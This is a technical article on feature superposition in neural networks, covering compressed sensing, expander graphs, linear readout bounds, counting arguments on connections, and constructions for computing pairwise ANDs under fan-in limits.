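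A second decoder shows more directly why so few connections can be enough. If exactly one of the features that a neuron reads is active, the neuron's value equals that feature's value. To identify the feature, the method gives each neuron a set of companion neurons, one for each binary digit of the features' index numbers. Each companion reads only the neuron's features whose index has a 1 in that digit, so the companions with nonzero values show which digits of the active feature's index are 1. Each neuron then votes for a feature and a value, and the decoder accepts a value when at least half of a feature's neurons vote for it. With ε = 1/8, each round at least halves the number of wrong entries, so ten active features take at most four rounds.

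This procedure resembles a method for correcting errors in transmitted messages, in which each bit takes part in only a few checks. *Efficient and Robust Compressed Sensing using High-Quality Expander Graphs* (2008) also makes this comparison, noting that expander codes rely on the same kind of expansion.

### Why the two sets of results agree

The bounds differ because they use different measures of size. If k features are active with value 1, the list of feature values has a Euclidean length of √k, but its absolute values add up to k. A neuron that reads all of them with equal positive weights has a value proportional to k, which is too large relative to √k but acceptable relative to k.

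*Restricted Isometry Property for General p-Norms* makes this exact by measuring size as the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers. The earlier argument then gives c ≥ kᵖ⁻¹/Dᵖ. This bound is proportional to k for p = 2, the Euclidean case, and constant for p = 1, the sum of absolute values. Guruswami and colleagues found a sharper contrast when a fixed fraction of the features can be active. The restricted isometry property for p = 2 then rules out a constant fan-in, while for p below 2 it requires each neuron, on average, to have most of its weight on a few connections.

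Sparse connections give a weaker recovery guarantee when the list is only approximately sparse, with many small values besides the k large ones. The guarantee for expanders limits the sum of the absolute errors, while the usual guarantee for dense matrices limits the Euclidean length of the error vector. For lists with exactly k nonzero entries, both guarantee exact recovery.

The isometry property is also a conservative test for sparse matrices, so a matrix can fail it and still be good for recovery. *Compressed Sensing Using Binary Matrices of Nearly Optimal Dimensions* (Lotfi and Vidyasagar, 2018) analyses 0–1 matrices using a condition on the vectors that W maps to zero. The resulting conditions for recovery are better by a factor of about 2.6 than those from the isometry property.

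### How many active features each neuron sees

The results so far ignore noise. In *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008) add random noise to every measurement and ask how many measurements any decoder, however powerful, needs to identify exactly which entries of the signal are nonzero. Each entry of their sparse matrices is nonzero with probability q, and they scale up the nonzero entries as q falls so that a feature's column has the same expected length at every q.

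They found that the effect of sparsity depends on the product kq. Since a neuron reads a fraction f/m of the features, this product is kf/m, the average number of active features that each neuron reads. There are three cases:

- If kf/m grows without limit as the problem gets larger, the lower bound is of the same order as for a dense matrix.
- If kf/m stays constant, the bound lies between the dense and very sparse cases.
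- If kf/m shrinks towards zero fast enough, the required number of neurons rises sharply, because most neurons read no active features and report only noise.

With ten active features out of 10,000, the boundary kf/m = 1 falls at a fan-in of 1,000. Suppose that, with dense weights, a single active feature affects a neuron about as strongly as the noise does. The bounds of Wang and colleagues are then 64 neurons at fan-ins of 10,000 and 1,000, 108 at a fan-in of 100, and 750 at a fan-in of 10.

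These are only lower bounds, and the true requirement can be much higher. With 750 neurons and a fan-in of 10, there are 7,500 connections for 10,000 features, so at least 2,500 features have no connection and no decoder can recover them.

The expander result fits this picture. Because m × c = n × f, the average number of active features per neuron also equals kc/n. For an expander with c of order log(m/k)/ε and n of order k log(m/k)/ε², this average is of order ε, a constant, compared with k for a dense matrix. Expanders therefore remove nearly all the connections that can be removed without adding neurons.

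### Reading features with one linear map

The main objection to applying these results is that a network layer doesn't solve a linear program. To use a feature, a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold. This simpler decoder needs more neurons.

Garg and colleagues asked how many neurons a linear readout needs to recover every feature to within a fixed error ε, whichever k features are active. They proved that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough and that about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary, even if the readout weights differ from the weights that store the features.

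The upper bound comes from adding up interference. If all inner products between columns are below ε/k, then k active features together contribute less than ε to any readout. With a dense random matrix, this argument gives n ≈ 4k² ln(m)/ε² neurons for m features. For 10,000 features, ten of them active, and an error of one half, this is about 14,700 neurons. For the same m and ε, the construction uses fewer neurons than features only if at most eight features can be active at once.

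Garg and colleagues extended this lower bound to features that are either on or off, where the readout only has to put each feature on the correct side of a threshold. Shi and colleagues point out that the linear bound doesn't cover decoders that do further nonlinear computation, so several layers working together might do better. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that earlier work proved that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can implement step-by-step sparse decoding. The proof only covers what their layers can compute, and training might not find a way to do this decoding.

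### Linear readout and the number of connections

A guarantee for every input also requires more connections per feature. Suppose there are more than ten features per neuron, each nonzero weight is 1/√c or −1/√c, and the readout uses the same weights. By Nelson and Nguyễn's argument from the previous section, more than 5c features then share a neuron with the same sign. This neuron adds 1/c to the inner product of each pair of these features, and the other neurons can cancel at most a fifth of that on average. Some feature in the group therefore has an average inner product of at least 0.8/c with the rest. If that feature is off and the k features that overlap with it most are on, its readout is at least 0.8k/c. To keep this below a threshold of one half, c must be above 1.6k, which is 16 connections in the example.

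Results on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma show that a spread somewhat above this level is enough. The lemma states that a random linear map into on the order of log(N)/ε² dimensions preserves the distances among all N points to within a factor of 1 ± ε. When the points are single features, this implies that their columns are nearly perpendicular. The original maps were dense, but Kane and Nelson's *Sparser Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2010) constructs maps of the same size in which only a fraction of order ε of the entries are nonzero. In these maps, each feature's connections always go to different neurons, which is how the maps avoid a limit on an earlier design, according to *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021).

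For linear readout, the inner products must be below ε/k. Kane and Nelson's construction then has k² log(m)/ε² neurons and k log(m)/ε connections per feature, up to constant factors. Each feature has more connections than in an expander, but they reach a smaller share of the layer, a fraction ε/k of the neurons. A guarantee for every input therefore requires a wide layer but not dense connections. Nelson and Nguyễn proved a lower bound on the connections per feature that any code with inner products this small needs, and it is below Kane and Nelson's number by only a factor of order log(k/ε).

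A readout with different weights might let each feature connect to fewer neurons, but the readout itself can then need many connections. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found that a small trained network encoded each feature in a sparse pattern of neurons and read the patterns with a pseudoinverse, the matrix that best undoes the encoding. The pseudoinverse of a sparse matrix usually has few zeros, so a limit on output connections could rule out this readout.

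### Most inputs instead of every input

The k² requirement comes from demanding success on every possible set of active features, including the unluckiest. Vompa proved that far fewer neurons are enough if the active features are fixed before the random weights are drawn. Without noise, a linear readout has an error below ε for every feature, with probability at least 1 − p, if

n ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/p)

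For ten active features, an error of one half and a failure rate of 1%, the requirement is about 1,160 neurons instead of 14,700, and it now grows in proportion to k. In simulations with 512 neurons and 4,096 features, of which up to 24 were active, the failure rates approached the predictions of a related approximation as failures became rare.

Vompa's matrices are dense, but a similar calculation works for the sparse random codes from the previous section. Suppose that active features have the value 1 and that a feature is reported as active if its readout is at least one half. An inactive feature then has kc²/n collisions with active features on average, and each adds 1/c or −1/c to its readout. A false report requires the positive contributions to outnumber the negative ones by at least c/2. If n = 2kc, the probability of this is below e^(−0.228c) by a standard exponential bound. With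 4.4 ln m connections per feature, the expected number of false reports per input is therefore below one, and the number of neurons is about 8.8k ln m.

If recovery only has to succeed on most inputs, a linear readout needs on the order of k log m neurons and log m connections per feature. Apart from constant factors, expander graphs decoded with a linear program need almost the same numbers.

### What this means for a limit on fan-in

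The same model shows how many neurons the example needs at different fan-ins. The following figures are for random codes with an average of at most one false report per 100 inputs:

| Average fan-in | Active features per neuron | Connections per feature | Neurons needed | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 900 | about 900 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 90 | about 900 | 11 |
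| 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 1,500 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 7 | 7,000 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 5 | 10,000 | 1 |

Removing 90% of the connections here requires almost no extra neurons, because each neuron still receives input from about one active feature on average. With fewer connections than that, the number of neurons has to rise, as in the analysis of Wang and colleagues. A fan-in of 100 still allows nearly seven features per neuron. Superposition disappears only at a fan-in of about five, where each feature could have its own neuron.

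The spread falls with the fan-in because collisions become rarer and a feature needs fewer connections to outweigh them. It can't fall to one without causing errors, because two features that share their only neuron with the same sign are indistinguishable. The smallest c that allows reliable recovery therefore limits the number of features per neuron, f/c. In the earlier estimate, the layer could still store two features per neuron at a fan-in of two because only one feature was active at a time and features were stored in opposite pairs. Opposite pairs fail when both features are active, but random codes with several connections per feature usually still allow both to be recovered.

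A limit on the next layer's fan-in matters too. A neuron that reads one feature through the same weights that store it needs c input connections. That is about 900 with dense storage and 15 at a fan-in of 100, so in the second case the readout also fits within the limit.

Trained networks may do worse than these random codes. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices from released models and feature dictionaries. For each matrix, they calculated how many features must be active before, in the worst case, no linear readout with a threshold can recover some feature. Every matrix reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random code of the same shape. If learned codes with limited connections have the same weakness, they will need more neurons than the table suggests or have to store fewer features.

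## How many features can a fixed number of connections compute?

The estimates so far concern layers that store features and read the same features back. Networks also compute new features, such as whether two input features are active together. Computation in superposition means computing m' new features with fewer than m' neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on the number of neurons and parameters (weights and biases) this requires. They derived the bounds by counting the information the parameters must hold, and the same kind of count limits how many features a neuron with few connections can help compute.

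### One architecture, many functions

Engineers use one network architecture for many tasks by changing its parameters. Each setting of the parameters computes only one function, so an architecture needs at least as many settings as there are functions it must be able to compute. For example, there are six ways to order three features. Two bits of parameters allow only four settings, so a network that can produce any of the six orders needs at least three bits.

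Adler and Shavit present the general proof as a message from Alice to Bob, who both know the network's architecture. Alice picks one of N functions and sends Bob only the parameters for it, as a string of bits. Bob runs the network on every possible input to find out which function it computes. Identifying one of N functions normally takes about log₂ N bits. Some functions may have shorter strings, but fewer than one in 1,000 can have a string more than ten bits shorter than that.

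The proof holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

Adler and Shavit apply it to two kinds of task. In the first, the network must output its m' input features in a different order. There are m'! possible orders, and

log₂(m'!) ≈ m' log₂ m' − 1.44m'

so the parameters need Ω(m' log m') bits, which means that the number of bits grows at least in proportion to m' log m'. The network must use the same input code and the same readout for every order. Otherwise it could leave the features where they are, and a change of labels on the outputs would do the work.

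In the second task, the network must compute, for each of m' chosen pairs of input features, whether both features are active (a pairwise AND). The functions in this class differ only in the order of their outputs. Adler and Shavit use one test input per pair, with only that pair's features active. Each test input should turn on exactly one output, and the order determines which one. There are again m'! functions, so the bound is the same.

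### From bits to neurons

A dense layer from n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. With a constant number of such layers and a constant number of bits per weight, a network stores on the order of n² bits. Computing m' features in these tasks therefore requires Ω(√(m' log m')) neurons, or equivalently, n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features.

For 4,096 features, log₂(4,096!) is about 43,250, so a single dense layer with one bit per weight, such as its sign, needs at least 208 neurons to be able to produce every order. Adler and Shavit constructed an explicit network that comes within a factor of order √(log m') of their bound on neurons. They point out that the bound limits how far anyone can compress a model by removing weights, storing them less precisely or training a smaller copy, if the architecture is to keep its full range of functions.

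*Circuits in Superposition*, a post about packing many small networks into a large one, gives a similar argument in a footnote, based on the minimum number of bits needed to specify each operation. Its sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, reached the same scaling by calculating noise instead of counting bits. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of small networks that fit grows with the square of the large network's width.

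### Why storage is so much cheaper

Garg and colleagues showed that k² log m neurons are enough for linear readout, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. By the earlier formula, 1,024 neurons can store about 8.9 million features with two active at a time and an error of one half. Doubling the width squares this number, to about 79 trillion. By contrast, a dense layer with one-bit weights can reorder at most about 71,000 features with 1,024 neurons and 254,000 with 2,048.

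The difference exists because the activations only have to identify the features active on a given input, while the weights have to specify what happens to every feature, including the inactive ones. Identifying two active features out of 8.9 million takes about 45 bits. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a related source of noise. The weights of a small network are still present when it is inactive, so they can pick up stray signals and pass them on.

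The gap also depends on which neurons are counted. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide a layer must be for the next layer to compute every pairwise AND of its features, when each AND has its own output neuron. For 4,096 features with ten active, their leading-order formula gives about 1,100 neurons, enough to compute all 8.4 million ANDs. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, because the outputs are not in superposition. The 8.4 million output neurons would have about nine billion input weights in total.

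### Networks that make mistakes

Real networks make errors, so Adler and Shavit extended the proof to networks that are wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is below one half. The original bound can fail for such networks. If all the functions in a class differ on just one input, a network can get that input wrong and needs no parameters to distinguish the functions.

The extended proof therefore uses only functions that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. Bob now recovers a version of Alice's function that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. This version differs from every other function in the set on more than a fraction ε, so Bob can identify Alice's function by picking the closest match, as in an error-correcting code.

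Reordering has at least ((1 − 2ε)m')! functions that are far enough apart. If a network may be wrong on 10% of inputs, the requirement for 4,096 features falls from 43,250 bits to about 33,500, and at 40% it falls to about 6,750. If the errors are random and each run is more likely right than wrong, Bob can repeat the run and take the most common answer, so the original bound still holds.

The choice of test inputs matters when measuring how accurately a network computes ANDs. Suppose a network with 1,000 input features must compute the ANDs of 4,096 of the 499,500 possible pairs. A network that always outputs zero is right on more than 99% of inputs with two active features. Adler and Shavit avoid this problem by measuring errors only on inputs that make one of the chosen ANDs true.

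### The effect of a fan-in limit

A network with fewer connections has fewer weights to hold information, but the positions of the remaining weights carry information too. Consider one layer of n neurons that reads from another layer of n neurons. Let each neuron have r nonzero input weights. This r is its physical fan-in, which can differ from its feature-level fan-in f. Specifying where a connection comes from takes log₂ n bits, and its weight takes b more. The layer therefore holds at most n × r × (log₂ n + b) bits. Setting this against the bits needed to reorder m' features gives

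m'/n ≤ r × (log₂ n + b) / (log₂ m' − 1.44)

When m' is at least n and weights have only a few bits, the last fraction is close to one or smaller. **The number of computed features per neuron is therefore at most of the order of the physical fan-in.**

With 512 neurons, describing a connection takes nine bits for its position and one for its sign. Specifying an arbitrary reordering of 4,096 features takes about 43,250 bits, so the network needs at least 43,250/10 = 4,325 connections. That is about 8.4 connections per neuron, slightly more than the eight features per neuron.

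This estimate is generous to the sparse network, because the order in which we list a neuron's connections carries no information. An exact count of the possible sets of connections and signs raises the minimum to 11 per neuron. The same count gives these upper limits for one layer of 512 neurons:

| Connections per neuron | Most features it could reorder | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 1.3 |
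| 2 | 1,120 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1,910 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 3,240 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 5,390 | 10.5 |
| 32 | 8,820 | 17 |
| 512 (dense) | 20,400 | 40 |

Doubling the fan-in less than doubles the limit, because each connection's position carries less information as the fan-in grows, and none in a dense layer.

The counting argument fills the earlier gap in the hypothesis that limited connectivity reduces superposition, because it applies to physical fan-in. It allows almost no superposition with one connection per neuron, but still allows about six features per neuron with eight.

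The same limit doesn't apply to features that a layer only passes on. If each neuron copies one neuron in the previous layer, 512 connections preserve all the features stored there, however many there are. But when a layer reads its features directly, as in the toy model, the identity m/n = f/c means it can store at most f features per neuron. Storage then loses its exponential advantage over computation, because that advantage depends on each neuron carrying an enormous number of features.

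The limit on computation also depends on depth and weight precision. The 4,325 connections are a total over all layers, so two layers of 512 neurons would need an average of 4.2 connections per neuron. If each weight held eight bits instead of one, the minimum for a single layer would fall to about five per neuron.

Trained networks may use much less of each weight than its storage format allows. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which the models could only memorise, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. In both, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which supports assuming a constant number of bits per weight. But the two estimates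 differ by a factor of about 4.5, so the limit for a trained network is uncertain by a similar factor.

### The same connections in a wider network

The count also limits how many features a given number of connections can compute in total, whatever the width. In *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks*, Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2017) showed how to encode any network with M nonzero weights by numbering the neurons and listing which neurons each one connects to. Neurons without connections can be left out, so each connection takes on the order of log M bits to locate, plus the bits for its weight. They used this encoding to prove lower bounds on the number of connections a network needs to approximate every function in a class.

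For reordering, m' log m' can't exceed a constant times M log M, so m' is at most of order M. Adding neurons doesn't change this limit, only the number of features per neuron.

A layer with 4,096 neurons can reorder 4,096 features without superposition, using 4,096 connections, one per neuron. By the exact count, a layer of 512 neurons with weights of 1 or −1 needs more than 5,000 connections to do the same. Sharing neurons between features therefore reduces the number of neurons needed for this task, but not the number of connections. Weights with more bits might reduce the number of connections, but only by a constant factor.

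If a layer's width is fixed, the number of features it can compute must therefore fall once the fan-in is low enough. Widening the layer while keeping the total number of connections fixed avoids this loss, but experiments are needed to show whether training uses the extra neurons.

### Functions with structure

The bound applies to almost all the functions in a class, but a network may learn one of the exceptions. One exception uses the earlier code, which has 50 features in a five-by-five grid of 25 neurons. If each neuron in the next layer copies the neuron one row above it, every feature's pattern moves down by one row and becomes the pattern of another feature. This reorders all 50 features with only 25 connections. A typical reordering takes 214 bits to specify, which requires at least 38 connections when there are 25 neurons and the weights are 1 or −1. The shift needs fewer because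 it moves all the features by the same rule.

Shi and colleagues note that one network that computes every pairwise AND of its inputs is narrower than Adler and Shavit's bound would allow for the same number of outputs. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the network always computes the same ANDs, so its parameters don't have to specify which ones.

It is unclear how closely the functions that language models learn resemble typical members of a large class. Adler and Shavit suggest studying this by considering the same architecture trained on many copies of a text, each with its words shuffled differently. If sufficiently different shuffles always led to substantially different functions, the parameters would need on the order of w log w bits, where w is the number of words in the text. They don't prove that the functions would differ.

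### When the order of the outputs is free

Much of the information in the bound is about the order of the outputs. If any order is acceptable, reordering features becomes trivial, and for pairwise ANDs the network only has to specify which pairs it computes. With m input features there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, and Adler and Shavit show that choosing m' of them takes at least

m' log₂(m(m − 1)/(2m')) bits

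How much this weakens the limit depends on how many pairs there are to choose from. The following exact counts are for 4,096 ANDs in a layer of 512 neurons, with ten bits per connection:

| Input features | Possible pairs | Bits needed if order is free | Minimum connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,128 | 8,120 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 34,260 | 6.7 |

With 128 inputs and a fan-in of only two, the limit would allow eight computed features per neuron. If the network had to compute all 8,128 pairs, the bound would be zero because there would be no choice of which pairs to compute. When errors are allowed on a small enough fraction of inputs, and m' is at most half the number of possible pairs, Adler and Shavit's bound for free order is Ω(m') bits, without the logarithm.

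A layer in a trained network can put its outputs in any order if the next layer's weights adapt to it. But those weights are also connections, so a count of the whole network's connections has to include them.

### A ceiling that training may not reach

The counting argument gives only an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. A network with enough connections might still be unable to do the task, because interference might become too large before the weights run out of capacity. Even if the right weights exist, training might not find them.

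In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained fully connected networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Each network had to report whether any in a list of four-way ANDs was true. At all three sizes, training errors first appeared when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons.

The largest network began making errors at about 64 ANDs. Choosing 64 of the 35,960 possible four-way ANDs takes about 670 bits, or about a third of a bit for each of the network's 2,048 input weights. This is well below the capacities measured in language models. At one bit per input weight, the counting limit would have allowed about 236 ANDs.

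## Do the known constructions for computing in superposition need dense connections?

Explicit constructions show which connections a working network needs, which a counting limit cannot do. The best-known constructions compute logical ANDs. In the universal-AND task, a layer receives m binary inputs, at most k of them active, and must make the AND of every pair available to the next layer. For each pair, some weighted sum of the layer's neurons must be within ε of the correct answer on every allowed input.

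Without superposition, each pair has its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has a fan-in of only two. But 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, so the layer needs 4,950 neurons and 9,900 connections.

### Neurons that read random subsets

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons can be enough when few inputs are active at once. Each neuron connects to each input with probability q = log² m/√n. The connections have weight 1 and the neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. On average, q²n = log⁴ m neurons connect to both inputs in a pair, and the next layer averages those neurons' outputs to read the AND of the pair.

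Other active inputs cause the errors. Suppose k inputs are active in total, and consider a neuron that reads both members of a pair:

- If both members are active, the neuron outputs 1 plus the number of other active inputs it reads. The excess averages (k − 2)q.
- If one member is active, the output should be zero, but it equals the number of other active inputs the neuron reads. This averages (k − 1)q.
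- If neither is active, the neuron responds only when it reads at least two of the active inputs. Its output averages about k(k − 1)q²/2.

The readout can therefore be too high but never too low. Its largest average error, (k − 1)q, shrinks as the layer gets wider because q does. Averaging over log⁴ m neurons keeps individual readings close to these averages. Hänni and colleagues use somewhat looser bounds and conclude that on the order of log⁸ m/ε² neurons are enough for a fixed k. The number of ANDs grows as m², so when m is large enough, the layer needs far fewer neurons than the number of ANDs it computes.

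The saving is much smaller at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million inputs. One neuron per AND would take 500 billion neurons, so the saving is only twentyfold before the division by ε², which reduces it further.

### A small fraction of the inputs can be a large number

This layer is sparse in that q tends to zero as m grows, but the fan-in, qm, still grows. At the width in the theorem, q is of order ε/log² m, so each neuron has on the order of εm/log² m inputs, which is nearly proportional to m. For a million inputs and an error of 1/4, this is about 1,300 inputs per neuron, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

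In a small network, the formula gives a dense layer. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, q is 21.2/31.6 = 0.67, so each neuron connects to about two thirds of the inputs. If two inputs are active, the AND of one of them with an inactive input has an average reading of 0.67. If three are active, this false reading averages 1.34, which is higher than the reading of 1 for a true AND with nothing else active. The construction first appeared in Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (2024). A reader commented there that with 100 inputs and 100 neurons the formula gives q = 2.12, which can't be a probability.

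The squared logarithm makes the proof work for every input, but a smaller q can be enough in practice. In a random layer, a given pair of inputs shares no neuron with probability (1 − q²)ⁿ. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and q = 0.1, the expected number of pairs that share no neuron is about 0.2 out of 4,950. Random connections therefore need a fan-in of at least about ten at this width.

### Some neuron must read both inputs

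Choosing the connections more carefully can reduce the fan-in further, but only to a point. Let g(x₁, x₂) be the readout for the AND of two inputs when all other inputs are zero, and combine its four values as follows:

g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0)

For a perfect AND, this mixed difference is 1. If each of the four values is off by less than ε, the difference is greater than 1 − 4ε, so it is positive whenever ε is at most 1/4.

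The readout is a constant plus a weighted sum of neurons, so its mixed difference is the weighted sum of the neurons' mixed differences. A neuron that doesn't read x₂ has the same output for (1,1) as for (1,0), and the same output for (0,1) as for (0,0), so its mixed difference is zero. The same is true of a neuron that doesn't read x₁. If no neuron read both inputs, the readout's mixed difference would be zero, which contradicts the previous paragraph. So for each pair, at least one neuron must read both inputs, whatever the weights, biases and activation function.

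A neuron with fan-in f reads f(f − 1)/2 pairs, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs in total. The number of neurons must therefore satisfy

n ≥ m(m − 1) / (f(f − 1))

For 100 inputs, this gives:

| Fan-in f | Pairs each neuron reads | Fewest neurons | Connections at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,650 | 4,950 |
| 5 | 10 | 495 | 2,475 |
| 10 | 45 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 190 | 27 | 540 |

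Superposition is impossible at a fan-in of two, as the first hypothesis predicts. But the limit on ANDs per neuron rises quickly with fan-in, to three at a fan-in of three and 45 at ten. The earlier counting limit of roughly f computed features per neuron doesn't apply here, because the list of ANDs is fixed.

For this task, a tighter limit on fan-in raises the minimum number of connections as well as the minimum number of neurons, because a few neurons with many inputs can cover the pairs with fewer connections than many neurons with few inputs.

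The bound also shows that the large fan-in of Hänni and colleagues' layer is mostly unavoidable. Rearranged, the bound requires f to be at least about m/√n, whereas their layer has f = m log² m/√n. If n grows only as a power of log m, every single-layer solution has a fan-in nearly proportional to m.

### How many neurons each pair needs

Every pair of inputs must share a neuron, but that alone is not enough. For example, 25 inputs can be arranged on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around, with one neuron for each of the 30 straight lines of five inputs. Every pair of inputs lies on exactly one line, so the arrangement meets the bound. With a bias of −1, two active inputs turn on exactly one neuron. But ten different pairs turn on that same neuron, so the next layer receives the same signal whichever of those pairs is active.

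Each AND therefore needs several neurons that have little else in common. Suppose five neurons receive both inputs of a pair, and one of them also receives a third input. If the third input and one member of the pair are active, the averaged readout is 1/5 instead of zero. With four shared neurons it would be 1/4, so every pair needs at least five to keep the averaged readout's error below 1/4. This raises the minimum number of neurons at a fan-in of ten from 110 to 550.

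Interference also limits fan-in from above. The average false reading is (k − 1)q, so keeping it below ε requires a fan-in below about εm/(k − 1). For 100 inputs with ten active and an error of 1/4, the limit is 2.8, which allows almost no sharing of neurons. With 10,000 inputs instead, the limit is 278. At that fan-in, computing all 50 million ANDs requires at least 1,300 neurons by the pair-coverage bound, and random connections need about 23,000 to cover every pair.

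### When the pair-coverage bound does not apply

The bound depends on the error limit of 1/4. Vaintrob and colleagues point out in a comment on their post that the sum (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, which needs no hidden neurons, is within 1/4 of the AND for all four input combinations. A neuron in the next layer can get the exact answer by applying a threshold to this sum, but that neuron reads both inputs, so the requirement then applies to the next layer instead.

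Hänni and colleagues require a small error because separability by a threshold can be too weak a guarantee. They prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold even though no single further layer makes their AND separable. This happens when some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, so the next layer would need to be arbitrarily steep.

The bound also applies only when outputs depend on pairs of inputs, so it doesn't cover the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which has 50 neurons and computes the ReLU of each of 100 inputs separately.

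### Random dense layers also work

A layer can control interference by limiting each neuron to a subset of the inputs or by using positive and negative weights that cancel. Hänni and colleagues proved that a fully connected layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases also makes every pairwise AND readable. It again uses on the order of 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

To read the AND of inputs i and j, the next layer adds the outputs of all neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and rescales the result. If j is inactive, the sign of its weight does not affect a neuron's output, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If both inputs are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, giving average outputs of 0.80 and 0.33 when the weights have variance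 1 and no other inputs are active.

This difference is the signal, and random variation between neurons is the noise. When two inputs are active, the typical error is about 4.3/√n, or 0.14 for 1,000 neurons. A sparse layer of the same width, with 100 inputs and a fan-in of 20, has false readings that average 0.2 and typically vary by 0.06. Both layers keep most false readings well below one half, so the sparse one does about as well with a fifth of the connections. This kind of computation therefore doesn't need dense connections when each input has its own neuron.

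In a comment, Vaintrob and colleagues also describe training a narrow network on the universal-AND task, then replacing its first layer with fixed random weights and training only the readouts. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the errors were about as small as when the first layer was trained. They called the evidence weak because they did not yet know how small an error should count as success.

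The result makes some evidence about trained networks harder to interpret. An AND that a researcher can read from a layer's activations may be there only by accident, and Shi and colleagues note that later layers need not use it.

### Inputs in superposition

Deeper in a network, a layer's input features usually already share neurons. Hänni and colleagues adapt their sparse construction to this case by decoding the features first. Suppose the previous layer holds h = Ex, where the columns of E have length one and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Multiplying h by Eᵀ approximately recovers the features x. The layer therefore applies the single matrix AEᵀ to h, where A is the sparse matrix from the original construction.

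Each neuron now also picks up the decoding errors of all the features it reads. With k active features, one readout has a typical error of √(k/n), so the sum over f features has one of √(fk/n). To keep this error small, the fan-in f must stay well below n/k, but covering every pair requires f to be at least about m/√n. Both conditions can hold only if n is well above (km)^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives the same power, m^(2/3), for fixed k, although its theorem states a smaller width of order √m.

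For example, suppose 1,000 neurons hold 10,000 features, with two active at a time. Covering every pair requires a feature-level fan-in of at least 316. At that fan-in, the typical decoding error in each neuron is 0.79, almost as large as the signal.

A random dense layer avoids this accumulation because it isn't designed to isolate individual features. The vector h contains contributions only from active features, no matter how many others the layer can store. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed k, such a layer works even when m is a large fixed power of n. In the same example, the typical error is about 0.15.

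A neuron's physical fan-in can be much smaller than its feature-level fan-in. Suppose the entries of E are random and normally distributed. Applying a ReLU to each entry of h then gives exactly the activations of a random dense layer with weights E. The next layer needs only one connection per neuron to make all the ANDs readable. Its neurons have a physical fan-in of one but a feature-level fan-in of m.

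The network needs many connections again when it uses the results. Reading one AND with a typical error of 1/4 takes a weighted sum over about 300 neurons. If the network must compute with many ANDs and store the results, each later neuron may need connections to most of the layer.

### Compressing and decompressing

Adler and Shavit built a network that also handles these later steps. It computes any chosen list of m' ANDs, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition.

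Their encoding matrix C has n rows and m columns. Each entry is 1 with probability of order (log m)/n and otherwise 0, so each feature connects to on the order of log m neurons. The decoding matrix D estimates each feature by averaging the neurons that carry it. The product DC therefore has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries are at most of order 1/log m. If few features are active, thresholding Dh at 1/2 would recover all of them.

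However, Dh has m entries and the network has only n neurons per layer, so Adler and Shavit never compute Dh by itself. They multiply D in advance by the matrix for the next step, and the network uses only the product.

The simplest example is a network that reorders the features. The layer applies CPD to h, where P is the matrix that reorders them. The decoding errors add up in each output neuron, but their total stays below 1/4 if n is a large enough multiple of √m log m. Two ReLU steps then turn values below 1/4 into exactly 0 and values above 3/4 into exactly 1. Since no error remains, the network can chain any number of these operations.

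### Output channels

For ANDs, suppose first that each input belongs to only one pair. Adler and Shavit assign a random set of about log m' neurons, called an output channel, to each AND. Both inputs of the pair connect to all the neurons in its channel. With a bias of −1, the channel turns on only if both inputs are active. The next step averages each channel and writes the result in a new code:

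h₁ = ReLU(C₁D₁ ReLU(C₀D₀h₀ − 1))

Here C₀ sends inputs to channels, D₁ averages the channels, and C₁ writes the outputs in superposition. The network contains only the products C₀D₀ and C₁D₁, both n × n matrices.

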